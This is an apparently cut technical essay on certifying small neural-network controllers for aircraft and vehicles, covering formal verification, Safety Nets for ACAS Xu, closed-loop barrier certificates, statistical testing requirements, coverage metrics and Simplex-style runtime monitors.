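The best-known success in this field concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers trained neural networks to replace a very large table of advisories. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network receives five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

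In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier verifiers could. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programming. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily contradict the ReLU function, and repairs the contradictions as it goes. It may have to split some units into an "on" case and an "off" case, but often the repairs are enough.

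The tests covered ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance system should have. One such property might be that the network never advises a strong turn when the other aircraft is far away and receding. Researchers later checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each check.

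### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Thirteen verifiers competed in VNN-COMP 2026, up from seven the year before, on 3,618 questions in 30 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the 2025 edition.

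The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, the largest being an image classifier. The questions about large networks are narrow, so this range doesn't show that size no longer matters. Each question about the largest classifier is whether small changes to one photograph, affecting anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, could alter the label. Questions about small control networks can cover every state the machine might be in.

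Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues report, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to answer each of 10,000 questions about an image classifier and 10,000 about a wider version of it. When each pixel could change by 2/255 of the brightness range, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the questions for the narrower network and 14.3 per cent for the wider one. For a pair of networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, it failed on 1.3 per cent for each. A tool called ReluSplitter can rewrite a network into another that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

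Developers can instead train a network so that its bounds stay tight. For a controller that is meant to be proved safe, this may be more useful than removing units.

A certifier also has to trust the verifier, which is a large program and may contain errors. The competition therefore includes questions with known answers, some with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026. That was a good result for a new tool, but an aviation authority would want more than a competition score before relying on a verifier.

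### Safety Nets, where the specification is complete

The ten ACAS Xu properties leave most of the networks' behaviour unspecified, so proving them cannot rule out unintended behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. In collision avoidance, an engineer can address this by requiring the network to agree everywhere with the original table, which already contains the right advisory for every state on a grid.

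No trained network does so perfectly. A Safety Net combines a network with a small table of the cases the network gets wrong. A program checks the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the design in 2021. They divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. A quick method based on bounds settled many boxes, and Reluplex and another solver checked the rest. Where the researchers could not prove consistency, they kept the table's entries.

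In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, instead ran their networks on every grid point and stored the points where the answer was wrong. This exhaustive testing of a finite set needs no verifier. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories, and each network covers 53,792 grid points. VCAS has nine networks with 4,053,465 points each.

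The researchers compared three activation functions, several depths and widths, and two ways of presenting the right answer, and trained every combination five times. They trained and tested on the full table because the network's task was to memorise it. Plain ReLU units did best, and widening the layers beyond 50 to 100 units helped little. The final HCAS networks have three hidden layers of 100 units and the VCAS networks have five.

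| | HCAS, 2026 | VCAS, 2026 | Damour and colleagues, 2021 (two designs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers checked | 2,151,680 grid points | 36,481,185 grid points | 304,000 boxes |
| Agreement between networks and table | 99.65% | 97.77% | 95.4% and 95.8% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB | about 122 MB and 218 MB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 162 kB and 39 kB |
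| Where the guarantee holds | at the grid points | at the grid points | throughout each box |

Agreement throughout a box is a stricter test than agreement at a point, so the higher agreement rates of 2026 do not show that the newer networks are better. The two guarantees also differ in flight, where an aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. Christensen and colleagues' system moves each input to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory, while the original system interpolates the scores between grid points, so the two can give different advisories for the same encounter.

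Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of the Safety Nets with that of the ACAS X table, which needs 4 GiB or more, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. Only the advisory at each grid point matters, so a plain list with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets occupy. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, and present the work as a demonstration of the method. A full ACAS Xu would have over a billion states in each part, and compression might save memory at that scale.

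The design is stronger as a certification argument. Christensen and colleagues map it to EASA's learning assurance objectives and point out that even a poor network would meet the verification objectives, because the table corrects every error. Nobody has to inspect the network's units. But the argument depends on having the right answer for every grid point in advance, and no table of right answers exists for lane-keeping from camera images.

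### From the network to the moving vehicle

These proofs cover only the network. A certifier also needs to know whether the aircraft will leave the taxiway, which depends on how it responds to commands over time. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that recent formal work on the stability of AI systems deals mainly with changes in the data, whereas control engineers use "stability" to describe the behaviour of a dynamic system.

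In a simplified model of the earlier centreline example, each degree of steering moves the aircraft a tenth of a metre sideways per time step, and the pavement ends 6.5 metres from the centreline. A realistic model would include the aircraft's heading. At an offset of x metres, the network commands −2x degrees, so the next offset is 0.8x. Beyond 5 metres to the right, the faulty unit changes the next offset to 1.6x − 4.

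One way to check this closed loop is to compute reachable sets, which contain every state the aircraft could be in after each step. If the aircraft starts between 0 and 6 metres to the right, its offset is between 0 and 5.6 metres after one step and between 0 and 4.96 metres after two. The range then shrinks by a fifth per step, so the aircraft stays on the pavement.

Tools can rarely compute the exact sets for a realistic vehicle, so they calculate larger sets that are easier to handle, and the excess can build up. A tool that treated offset and command as unrelated ranges would combine offsets of 0 to 6 metres with commands of −10 to 0 degrees and calculate a range of −1 to 6 metres for the next offset. After three steps its range would include 6.6 metres, which is off the pavement, although no real path leads there. Better tools track how the command depends on the offset.

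A barrier certificate proves that a vehicle stays safe however long it runs, without following it step by step. It is a function B of the state that is at or below a chosen threshold wherever the vehicle starts and above that threshold wherever the vehicle would be unsafe. The engineer proves that if B is at or below the threshold, it will still be there after the next step, so the vehicle can never reach an unsafe state. For the taxiing aircraft, B can be the distance from the centreline and the threshold 6 metres. From 6 metres on the right the next distance is 5.6 metres, from 6 metres on the left it is 4.8, and from smaller offsets it is never more than 5.6.

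This proves that the loop is safe even though the network steers the wrong way beyond about 6.7 metres, because an aircraft that starts within 6 metres never gets that far. The certificate still holds if gusts push the aircraft up to 0.4 metres per step, since 5.6 + 0.4 = 6. But with a steady push of 0.5 metres per step, the aircraft goes from 6 metres to 6.1, 6.26 and 6.52, and leaves the pavement.

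Finding such a function is usually the hard part. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, find one for monotone systems, in which a larger state or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. The taxiing example is monotone, so checking an offset of 6 metres with the strongest gust to the right covers every smaller offset and gust on that side. Alavi and colleagues train a network to serve as the barrier function and check it at a limited number of points by querying a simulator. If the procedure succeeds, the certificate is valid for the system the simulator represents. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic model with 1,000, while the methods they compared theirs with either did not converge or ran out of memory.

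Those figures rely on the system being monotone, and steering is not monotone once the model includes heading. A larger offset to the right makes a good controller turn further left, so an increase in one part of the state decreases another. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system may include motions that the real vehicle never makes, and those motions can make a proof fail.

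Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) begin with the controller in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*. Their controllers compute a vector of hidden values η from a measurement y by solving

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b)

where φ is the activation function and W, U and b hold trained numbers. Because η appears on both sides, units can feed back to one another. An ordinary ReLU network is the special case without such loops. The equation has exactly one solution if a growth factor calculated from the absolute values in W is below 1. The pair of units in the previous section that ran away together had a growth factor of 1.1 and would fail this test.

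To prove stability, Calafiore and El Ghaoui use only the fact that a ReLU's output lies between zero and its input. They look for a measure of the vehicle's distance from equilibrium that shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. Adding a unit makes the matrices in this search slightly larger but does not double the number of cases. But the method sometimes fails to certify a stable controller, because the proof has to hold for every function that satisfies this bound. It also requires a known linear model of the vehicle and a controller without memory, which calculates η afresh from each measurement.

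### Nineteen smooth units with memory

A neural circuit policy (NCP) has memory, and its recurrent part has no ReLU units. Both facts make proof harder than one would expect from its 19 neurons.

A verifier can split a ReLU exactly into two straight pieces, but the S-shaped function in an NCP's synapses is curved everywhere. Splitting its input range into smaller pieces tightens straight-line bounds but never makes them exact, so the number of pieces depends on how much precision the proof needs. Each of the 253 synapses has its own S-shaped function and multiplies that function's output by a difference that depends on the receiving unit's state. For a verifier, the number of synapses is therefore a better measure of the network's size than the number of units, which is 19.

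Memory makes the loss of precision accumulate. Take the unit from the earlier example, with a leak of strength 1 and a synapse of strength 4. If it starts no higher than 0.8, it never exceeds 0.8. With Hasani and colleagues' solver and steps of a tenth of a second, its next state is

(x + 0.4·S) / (1.1 + 0.4·S)

where S is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the synapse is open. Interval arithmetic uses the largest S above the line and the smallest below it, and gives an upper limit of 1.2/1.1 = 1.09 after one step. When the tool feeds this limit back in, it rises to 2.77 after ten steps and approaches 4 in the long run.

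In this case an engineer can stop the drift with Hasani and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that the state stays between 0 and 1. The theorem is a useful starting point for any proof about an NCP, but a proof about steering also has to relate the states to one another and to the camera images. Following the controller through a minute of driving at 30 images a second means chaining together 1,800 copies of it, with 34,200 unit updates, or several times that if the solver takes several steps per image. A barrier certificate avoids following each step, but its function has to cover the controller's 19 internal states as well as the vehicle's states.

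Some verifiers accept networks of this general kind. Ladner and colleagues list support for recurrent networks in several tools, and the NNV tool can also analyse networks defined by differential equations. But the competition's overview of its test networks includes no recurrent or continuous-time ones, so its results don't measure how well these tools would handle an NCP.

### Pixels, vehicle models and rounded numbers

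For a controller that steers by camera, the greatest difficulty is stating the property to be proved. An engineer would like to prove that "whenever the car is right of the lane centre, the command is to the left", but nobody can write "right of the lane centre" as a formula over pixel values. The usual substitute is robustness, which means that the output barely changes when the pixels of a given image change slightly. A controller can be robust in this sense even if its original output was wrong. The permitted changes are also tiny. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

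Another substitute is to put a second network in front of the controller that draws the camera image from a few numbers. One set of questions in VNN-COMP 2026 does this for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The combined network takes the offset from the centreline, the heading error, and two numbers that stand for other variations in the scene. An engineer can then state properties in metres and degrees, and the verifier has to handle only four inputs instead of thousands. The proof covers only images that the drawing network can produce, so if that network never draws a seam of fresh tar, the controller's response to one remains unknown. Engineers would also need data showing that the drawn images represent the real ones well enough.

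A closed-loop proof also relies on a model of the vehicle. The model may be a set of equations, as in Calafiore and El Ghaoui's work, or a simulator, as in Alavi and colleagues'. One competition benchmark replaces the equations of a small quadrotor with a trained network so that the verifier has only ReLU units to handle. A proof about that loop applies to a real quadrotor only if the trained network matches the quadrotor's behavior closely enough. As the taxiing example shows, gusts can be enough to invalidate a correct proof. Engineers can allow for model error by including disturbances up to a stated size, but they have to find that size by measurement, and a larger allowance makes the proof harder.

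The last gap is between the mathematics and the computer. Verifiers commonly use exact real numbers, while processors round. Developers also often quantise a network for a small processor, which means storing its weights with very few digits. Suppose that quantising the example function changes the weight on relu(x − 1) from −1 to −0.99. At x = 2 the output is then 2 − 0.99 = 1.01, so the claim that the output never exceeds 1 is false for the quantised version, despite a complete proof for the original. The remedy is to leave a margin. The two versions differ by at most 0.01 for x from 0 to 2, so the original proof is still useful if a limit of 1.01 is acceptable.

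VNN-COMP's organisers faced a related problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly when run on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently on other systems. A few tools allow for rounding themselves, including PyRAT, which came third, when it runs on an ordinary processor.

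Engineers can also verify the quantised network itself, which fits EASA's requirement that developers verify the converted model as well as the trained one. The competition includes quantised traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all +1 or −1.

### What people have to understand

None of the proofs in this section required anyone to know what a unit does. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 units whose roles nobody had described, and a verifier would handle the centreline network the same way whether or not an engineer had recognised its far-right unit. For a proof, the network has to be analysable, which depends on the type of unit, the number of inputs, how tight the bounds are, and whether the controller has memory. A ReLU network with 300 units and five inputs may well be easier to verify than an NCP with 19 units, even though the NCP is easier for a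 person to describe.

A certifier who receives a proof still has to understand the statement it proves, and judge whether the input set covers the operational design domain, whether the forbidden outputs include every dangerous one, and whether the vehicle model is close enough to the real vehicle. Inspecting the network can help by suggesting what to forbid, which a verifier cannot do. An engineer who noticed the weight of 8 in the centreline network would know to ask about offsets beyond 5 metres, and a verifier could then settle the question for all such offsets.

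## What testing can show, and how much of it is needed

A property can be proved only if someone can write it down, and the most important properties of a controller that steers by camera are hard to write down. Testing requires less, because a tester can run the controller, see where the vehicle goes, and judge whether that was acceptable. It is harder to know how many acceptable runs justify a claim that failures are rare.

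### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in any one trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). This is the chance that a controller exactly at the limit would have passed anyway. An engineer who will accept a chance of at most a therefore needs

n = ln(1/a) / p

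failure-free trials. For 95 per cent confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is about 3, so the engineer needs about 3/p trials. For 99 per cent it is 4.6/p. If one failure occurs along the way, the figure for 95 per cent rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

Applied to the FAA's rates, with each flight hour as one trial, the formula gives these test times:

| Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | One copy running nonstop | 1,000 copies running nonstop |
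|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

For now, EASA and the draft industry standard go no higher than level C, the level for major conditions. A company with enough test rigs could complete the 300,000 hours of testing listed for those conditions in the first row.

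The target in the bottom row has been an obstacle since long before neural controllers. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They also examined the shortcut of extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

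Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reaches the same limit using Bayesian reasoning, which treats probability as an observer's degree of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

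Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation guidelines of the time, which set no numerical targets for software errors because no available method gave trustworthy results. The draft standard for machine learning includes performance thresholds, which reopens the question of whether to set numerical targets.

### Road deaths

The target for cars is less extreme. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a required test distance of 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years.

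Those durations depend on the size of the fleet. A commercial operator with 5,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in just over a year. But the cars would already be carrying passengers, so the evidence would come too late for the decision it was supposed to inform. Less serious events require fewer test miles because they are more frequent. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula gives only about 4 million miles, so a developer could show before release that injuries are no more frequent than with human drivers.

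Road data also go out of date. If a car in the test fleet kills someone, its developers will presumably change the software, and the miles already driven will have tested only the earlier version of the controller.

### What small size changes

The formula has no term for the number of units because the tester looks only at the controller's outputs. A controller with 19 units therefore needs as many failure-free hours as one with 19 million.

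Each simulated hour takes less computation when the controller is small. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could test real-time systems much faster than real time, because such systems normally use most of their computer's capacity. A tiny controller is an exception. The recurrent part of the 2020 NCP has 253 synapses, so with ten solver steps per image it evaluates about 76,000 S-shaped functions per second of driving, which should take an ordinary processor around a millisecond. If the vehicle simulation ran equally fast, 1,000 processors could simulate three billion hours in about four months.

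This is a real advantage for a controller that reads offset and heading from conventional sensors. With a camera, the simulator also has to render every image and run the convolutional layers on it, which takes far longer than running the 19 units. In either case, the count applies to real driving only if the simulator leaves out nothing that matters as often as once in a billion hours. The only known way to establish that is to observe the road for a comparable time.

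The trials must also be independent. Successive images from a drive are nearly identical, and a recurrent controller has memory, so counting a whole drive as one trial is more defensible than counting each image. Counting images would let a tester claim a failure probability below 3 in 100,000 per image after one sunny hour of driving, which contains 108,000 images at 30 a second. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines trials that influence one another. In its analysis of autonomous vehicles, consecutive failures require more further testing than the same number of scattered failures.

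### Bounds that depend on the number of parameters

A network's size matters statistically when developers want to count the training data as evidence. Training selects weights that do well on those examples, so a good score on them partly reflects the selection. A generalisation bound limits how far the error in the field can exceed the error on the training examples. The bound depends on the model's capacity, roughly the number of different functions that training could have produced.

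The simplest such bound extends the formula above. Take a network with 500 parameters, close to the 482 in the smallest control network that Farsang and colleagues tested, and store each parameter in 8 bits. That makes 4,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. Any one of them with a failure probability above p gets through n independent examples with a chance of at most e^(−np). The chance that at least one bad network gets through is therefore at most 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as large. Setting this equal to a gives

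n = (4,000 · ln 2 + ln(1/a)) / p ≈ 2,776 / p

The same calculation gives about 416,000/p for all 75,000 parameters of the 2020 system, including the front end. The table assumes 95 per cent confidence and a network that makes no unacceptable error on any example.

| | Separate test set, any size of network | Training data, 500 parameters | Training data, 75,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability shown by a million examples | 0.0003% | 0.28% | 42% |
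| Examples needed for 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 278 million | 42 billion |
| Examples needed for 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 2.8 trillion | 416 trillion |

Neither network comes near the target rates. With the front end included, a million faultless examples support only the claim that the controller fails less than 42 per cent of the time. This bound is a worst case, and a real controller with that record would almost certainly do much better. Tighter bounds exist, but for a single network fixed in advance, the number of examples needed is again 3/p, so no refinement of this argument can reduce it further.

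The clear advantage of a small network thus disappears when developers collect a separate test set instead of reusing their training data. A certifier can insist on a separate set, which also needs far fewer examples, so the advantage matters little.

The same arithmetic applies when test data influence the choice of controller. Lechner and colleagues chose their car's weights partly by looking at held-back data, so those data were no longer completely independent of the choice. If a team tries 1,000 versions on one test set and keeps a version that passes, the requirement grows from 3/p to (ln 1,000 + 3)/p, or about 9.9/p. This increase is modest, but the team can calculate it only if it has recorded how many versions it tried.

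### Letting earlier evidence shorten the test

A certifier usually knows something about a controller before testing it. Engineers may have proved some of its properties or inspected its units, and Bayesian statistics can account for this evidence through a prior, a description of the certifier's beliefs before the test. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has enough evidence to justify that much detail. When the test produces few or no failures, the unjustified detail in the prior can determine the conclusion.

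Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least confidence after the test. That prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above the rate the assessor hopes to rule out, where a bad controller is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

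For a test without failures, very small rates and a final confidence of 95 per cent, their theorem reduces to

n = ln(19 · (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. With θ at 10 per cent, the requirement rises from Kalra and Paddock's classical figure of 275 million miles to 476 million. At 50 per cent it is 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure, and at 90 per cent it falls to 69 million. At 95 per cent it is zero, because the assessor already believed the conclusion before any testing.

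For the aviation target, prior confidence helps too little to matter. With 90 per cent prior confidence in a failure rate 100 times lower than one in a billion, the test still takes about 755 million failure-free hours. At the rate for major conditions, the same confidence reduces the test from 300,000 hours to about 75,000.

A proof or an inspection therefore has a measurable value, but only if someone can justify θ. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that θ would come from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. For a proof, this requires knowing how often vehicles with proved controllers have still failed because the property omitted a case or the vehicle model was wrong.

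Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly a record of success builds confidence. If an observer starts with no opinion and a method succeeds n times out of n, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes 98. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and no one has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They thought statistics on large populations of small, similar programs could one day support a claim that a simple design is free of faults, but no such population of certified neural controllers exists.

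The experiment with planted faults suggested earlier could show sooner how much confidence inspection justifies. Suppose half of all candidate controllers have a dangerous fault, and inspectors catch 80 per cent of the faulty ones and never reject a good one. Among controllers that pass, the share without a fault is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent. With that share in the formula, the road test falls from 273 million miles to 124 million. That is a substantial saving for some weeks of engineers' work, and it gives supporters of inspectable networks a definite target.

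The example is generous in treating "without a fault" as a death rate below about one per 9 billion miles. Inspecting 19 units cannot support that claim while the convolutional layers remain opaque. Zhao and colleagues expect strong prior confidence to come mainly from simple conventional backup systems.

Doubt about an analysis also affects the risk to the people on board. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10 per cent have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong, so making the proof of 10⁻⁷ more precise would not help.

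Testing reduces this kind of doubt very efficiently. A model that crashes once in 100 flights has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 flights safely, so after 1,000 safe flights the passenger's risk in Strigini's example drops to roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A cautious assessor would assume a lower crash rate for bad models, such as one in 1,000, because it would be harder to detect. Even then, the risk after 1,000 safe flights is only about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Moderate amounts of testing rule out gross errors in a proof or an inspection, but demonstrating the last few orders of magnitude of reliability is a different task.

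The records have to be detailed enough to show how the system failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only "failure", an assessor who makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still be dangerously optimistic about the software's safety. A comparable log for a steering controller would need to record the direction and size of each error.

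### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers have tried to measure test quality without counting failures. A single test covers all of a network's code, so they measure the activity of its units instead. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Later variants divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach.

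Tests can reach 100 per cent neuron coverage of the centreline network without revealing that it turns the wrong way beyond 6.7 metres. Tests at 3 metres left and 5.5 metres right activate all three units. At 5.5 metres right, the network commands 7 degrees left instead of the required 11, but a tester who checked only the direction would pass it.

Experiments on larger networks gave similar results. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural inputs and the number of misclassified inputs in it. They suspected that earlier successes came from the adversarial search used to create the tests, which looks for errors directly. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues deliberately generated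 tests that raised coverage. These tests revealed fewer defects and looked less natural.

Neuron coverage is an even weaker measure for small networks. A few varied drives would probably push all 19 units of an NCP past any reasonable threshold, so a superficial test campaign could score as well as a thorough one. Low coverage can still be informative, because a unit that never responds in any test needs an explanation.

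### A certificate that ignores the inside

If testing doesn't involve examining the network's units, a regulator could stop requiring transparency. Levy and Perl (2026) propose this in *Bounding the Black Box*, under the heading "Safety, Not Transparency". An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input disturbances to cover, such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. The developer then estimates the failure probability by sampling, without access to the weights.

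The tool RoMA takes one image that the network classifies correctly and creates many altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a set threshold. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many images and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average.

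The idea appeals to a certifier because the authority has to state publicly what failure rate it accepts, and because an independent laboratory can repeat the test. In a comparison on the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Levy and Perl use the example of an emergency braking system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. An error of 1 per cent is ten million times larger than that. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion value lies six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme value in a sample of 1,000 copies is typically a little over three away. The test for a bell curve therefore checks only the middle of the distribution, although the certificate depends on the tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of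 catastrophic errors.

Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100)/(2δ²) samples to keep the margin of error below δ with 99 per cent confidence. For δ = 10⁻⁹, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Simply counting failures would take only 4.6 billion trials. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give it for this case, and they present the braking system as a proof of concept without measured failure rates.

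RoMA's score is a probability per disturbed image, but the target is a rate per hour. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often each disturbance occurs on the road. RoMA also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so errors on undisturbed images need a separate test. A steering controller has no list of scores for right and wrong answers, so RoMA would need adapting before it could assess an NCP.

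Black-box certification is reasonable for less demanding failure rates, and counting failures may work better than fitting a curve. A developer who can run 300,000 hours of representative tests has good evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour without having to explain any of the network's units.

### When operation differs from the test

That claim depends mostly on the tests being representative. The zero-failure formula, the generalisation bound, the conservative Bayesian method and the black-box certificate all assume that conditions occur in the same proportions in testing as in service.

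Suppose aircraft at one airport drift more than 6.7 metres to the right, where the centreline network gives its wrong turn, on one taxi run in a million. A test campaign of 100,000 runs there will probably record no failures. At a windier airport, aircraft drift that far on one run in a thousand. The failure rate is a thousand times higher, although the weights, the code and even the ODD are the same. Littlewood and Strigini warned that measuring a program's reliability in one environment does not let anyone calculate its reliability in another.

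Developers can respond by collecting better data, which must be both representative, containing each condition as often as it occurs in service, and complete, containing every condition that matters. These requirements conflict when conditions are rare. If a certain kind of glare appears on one drive in 10,000, a representative set of 1,000 drives has a 90 per cent chance of not containing it. Testers therefore add rare conditions on purpose. They then have to weight the results by how often those conditions occur in service, and errors in the weights cause errors in the claimed failure rate.

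EASA's MLEAP project is meant to turn such considerations into methods that applicants can use. According to EASA's *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project*, the first report set out a general framework for most of the machine learning steps in the W-shaped process. EASA planned to try the methods on cases from air traffic control, maintenance and airworthiness. Methods of this kind can show that a data set covers the conditions its developers listed, but not that the list is complete. Inspecting the network's units may suggest conditions to add.

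After approval, operating conditions also move away from those tested as taxiways are resurfaced, new vehicles arrive and cameras age. Levy and Perl accept that a material shift invalidates their certificate immediately, and they rely on an onboard monitor to detect the shift and bring the vehicle to a safe state.

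## Whether a runtime monitor can stand in for transparency

Besides detecting a change in conditions, an onboard monitor can switch control from the network to a backup controller whenever the vehicle is about to get into danger. If this works whatever the network does, a certifier can concentrate on the monitor and the backup, which are conventional software, and nobody has to understand the network's units.

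The US Air Force has had a runtime monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it rescued a student pilot in May 2016. He had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, so a neural controller in the same dive would have triggered it too.

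### The Simplex design

Many of these systems follow the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. At every time step, the untrusted controller proposes a command. A monitor reads the vehicle's state from trusted sensors and checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe if the command were carried out. If it could, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch passes on the backup's command, which might be to brake to a halt.

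*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional version in which the backup stays in control for good once it takes over. The paper's own version hands control back to the neural controller and retrains it while the system is in use. Handing back control makes sense, because a car that stopped for good at every alarm would be of little use. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes a controller that switches in both directions. Retraining in service is harder to certify, because the first approvals are meant for networks with fixed weights.

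Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor and backup does not get harder as the main controller grows, and that developers can change the controller without repeating that verification. The safety argument would therefore be the same for a controller with 19 units as for one with 19 million.

### How early the switch must act

The monitor has to identify the states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits at that moment. The recoverable set is a subset of the admissible states. If the backup takes over anywhere in this set, the vehicle stays in it from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop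 it from hitting the wall.

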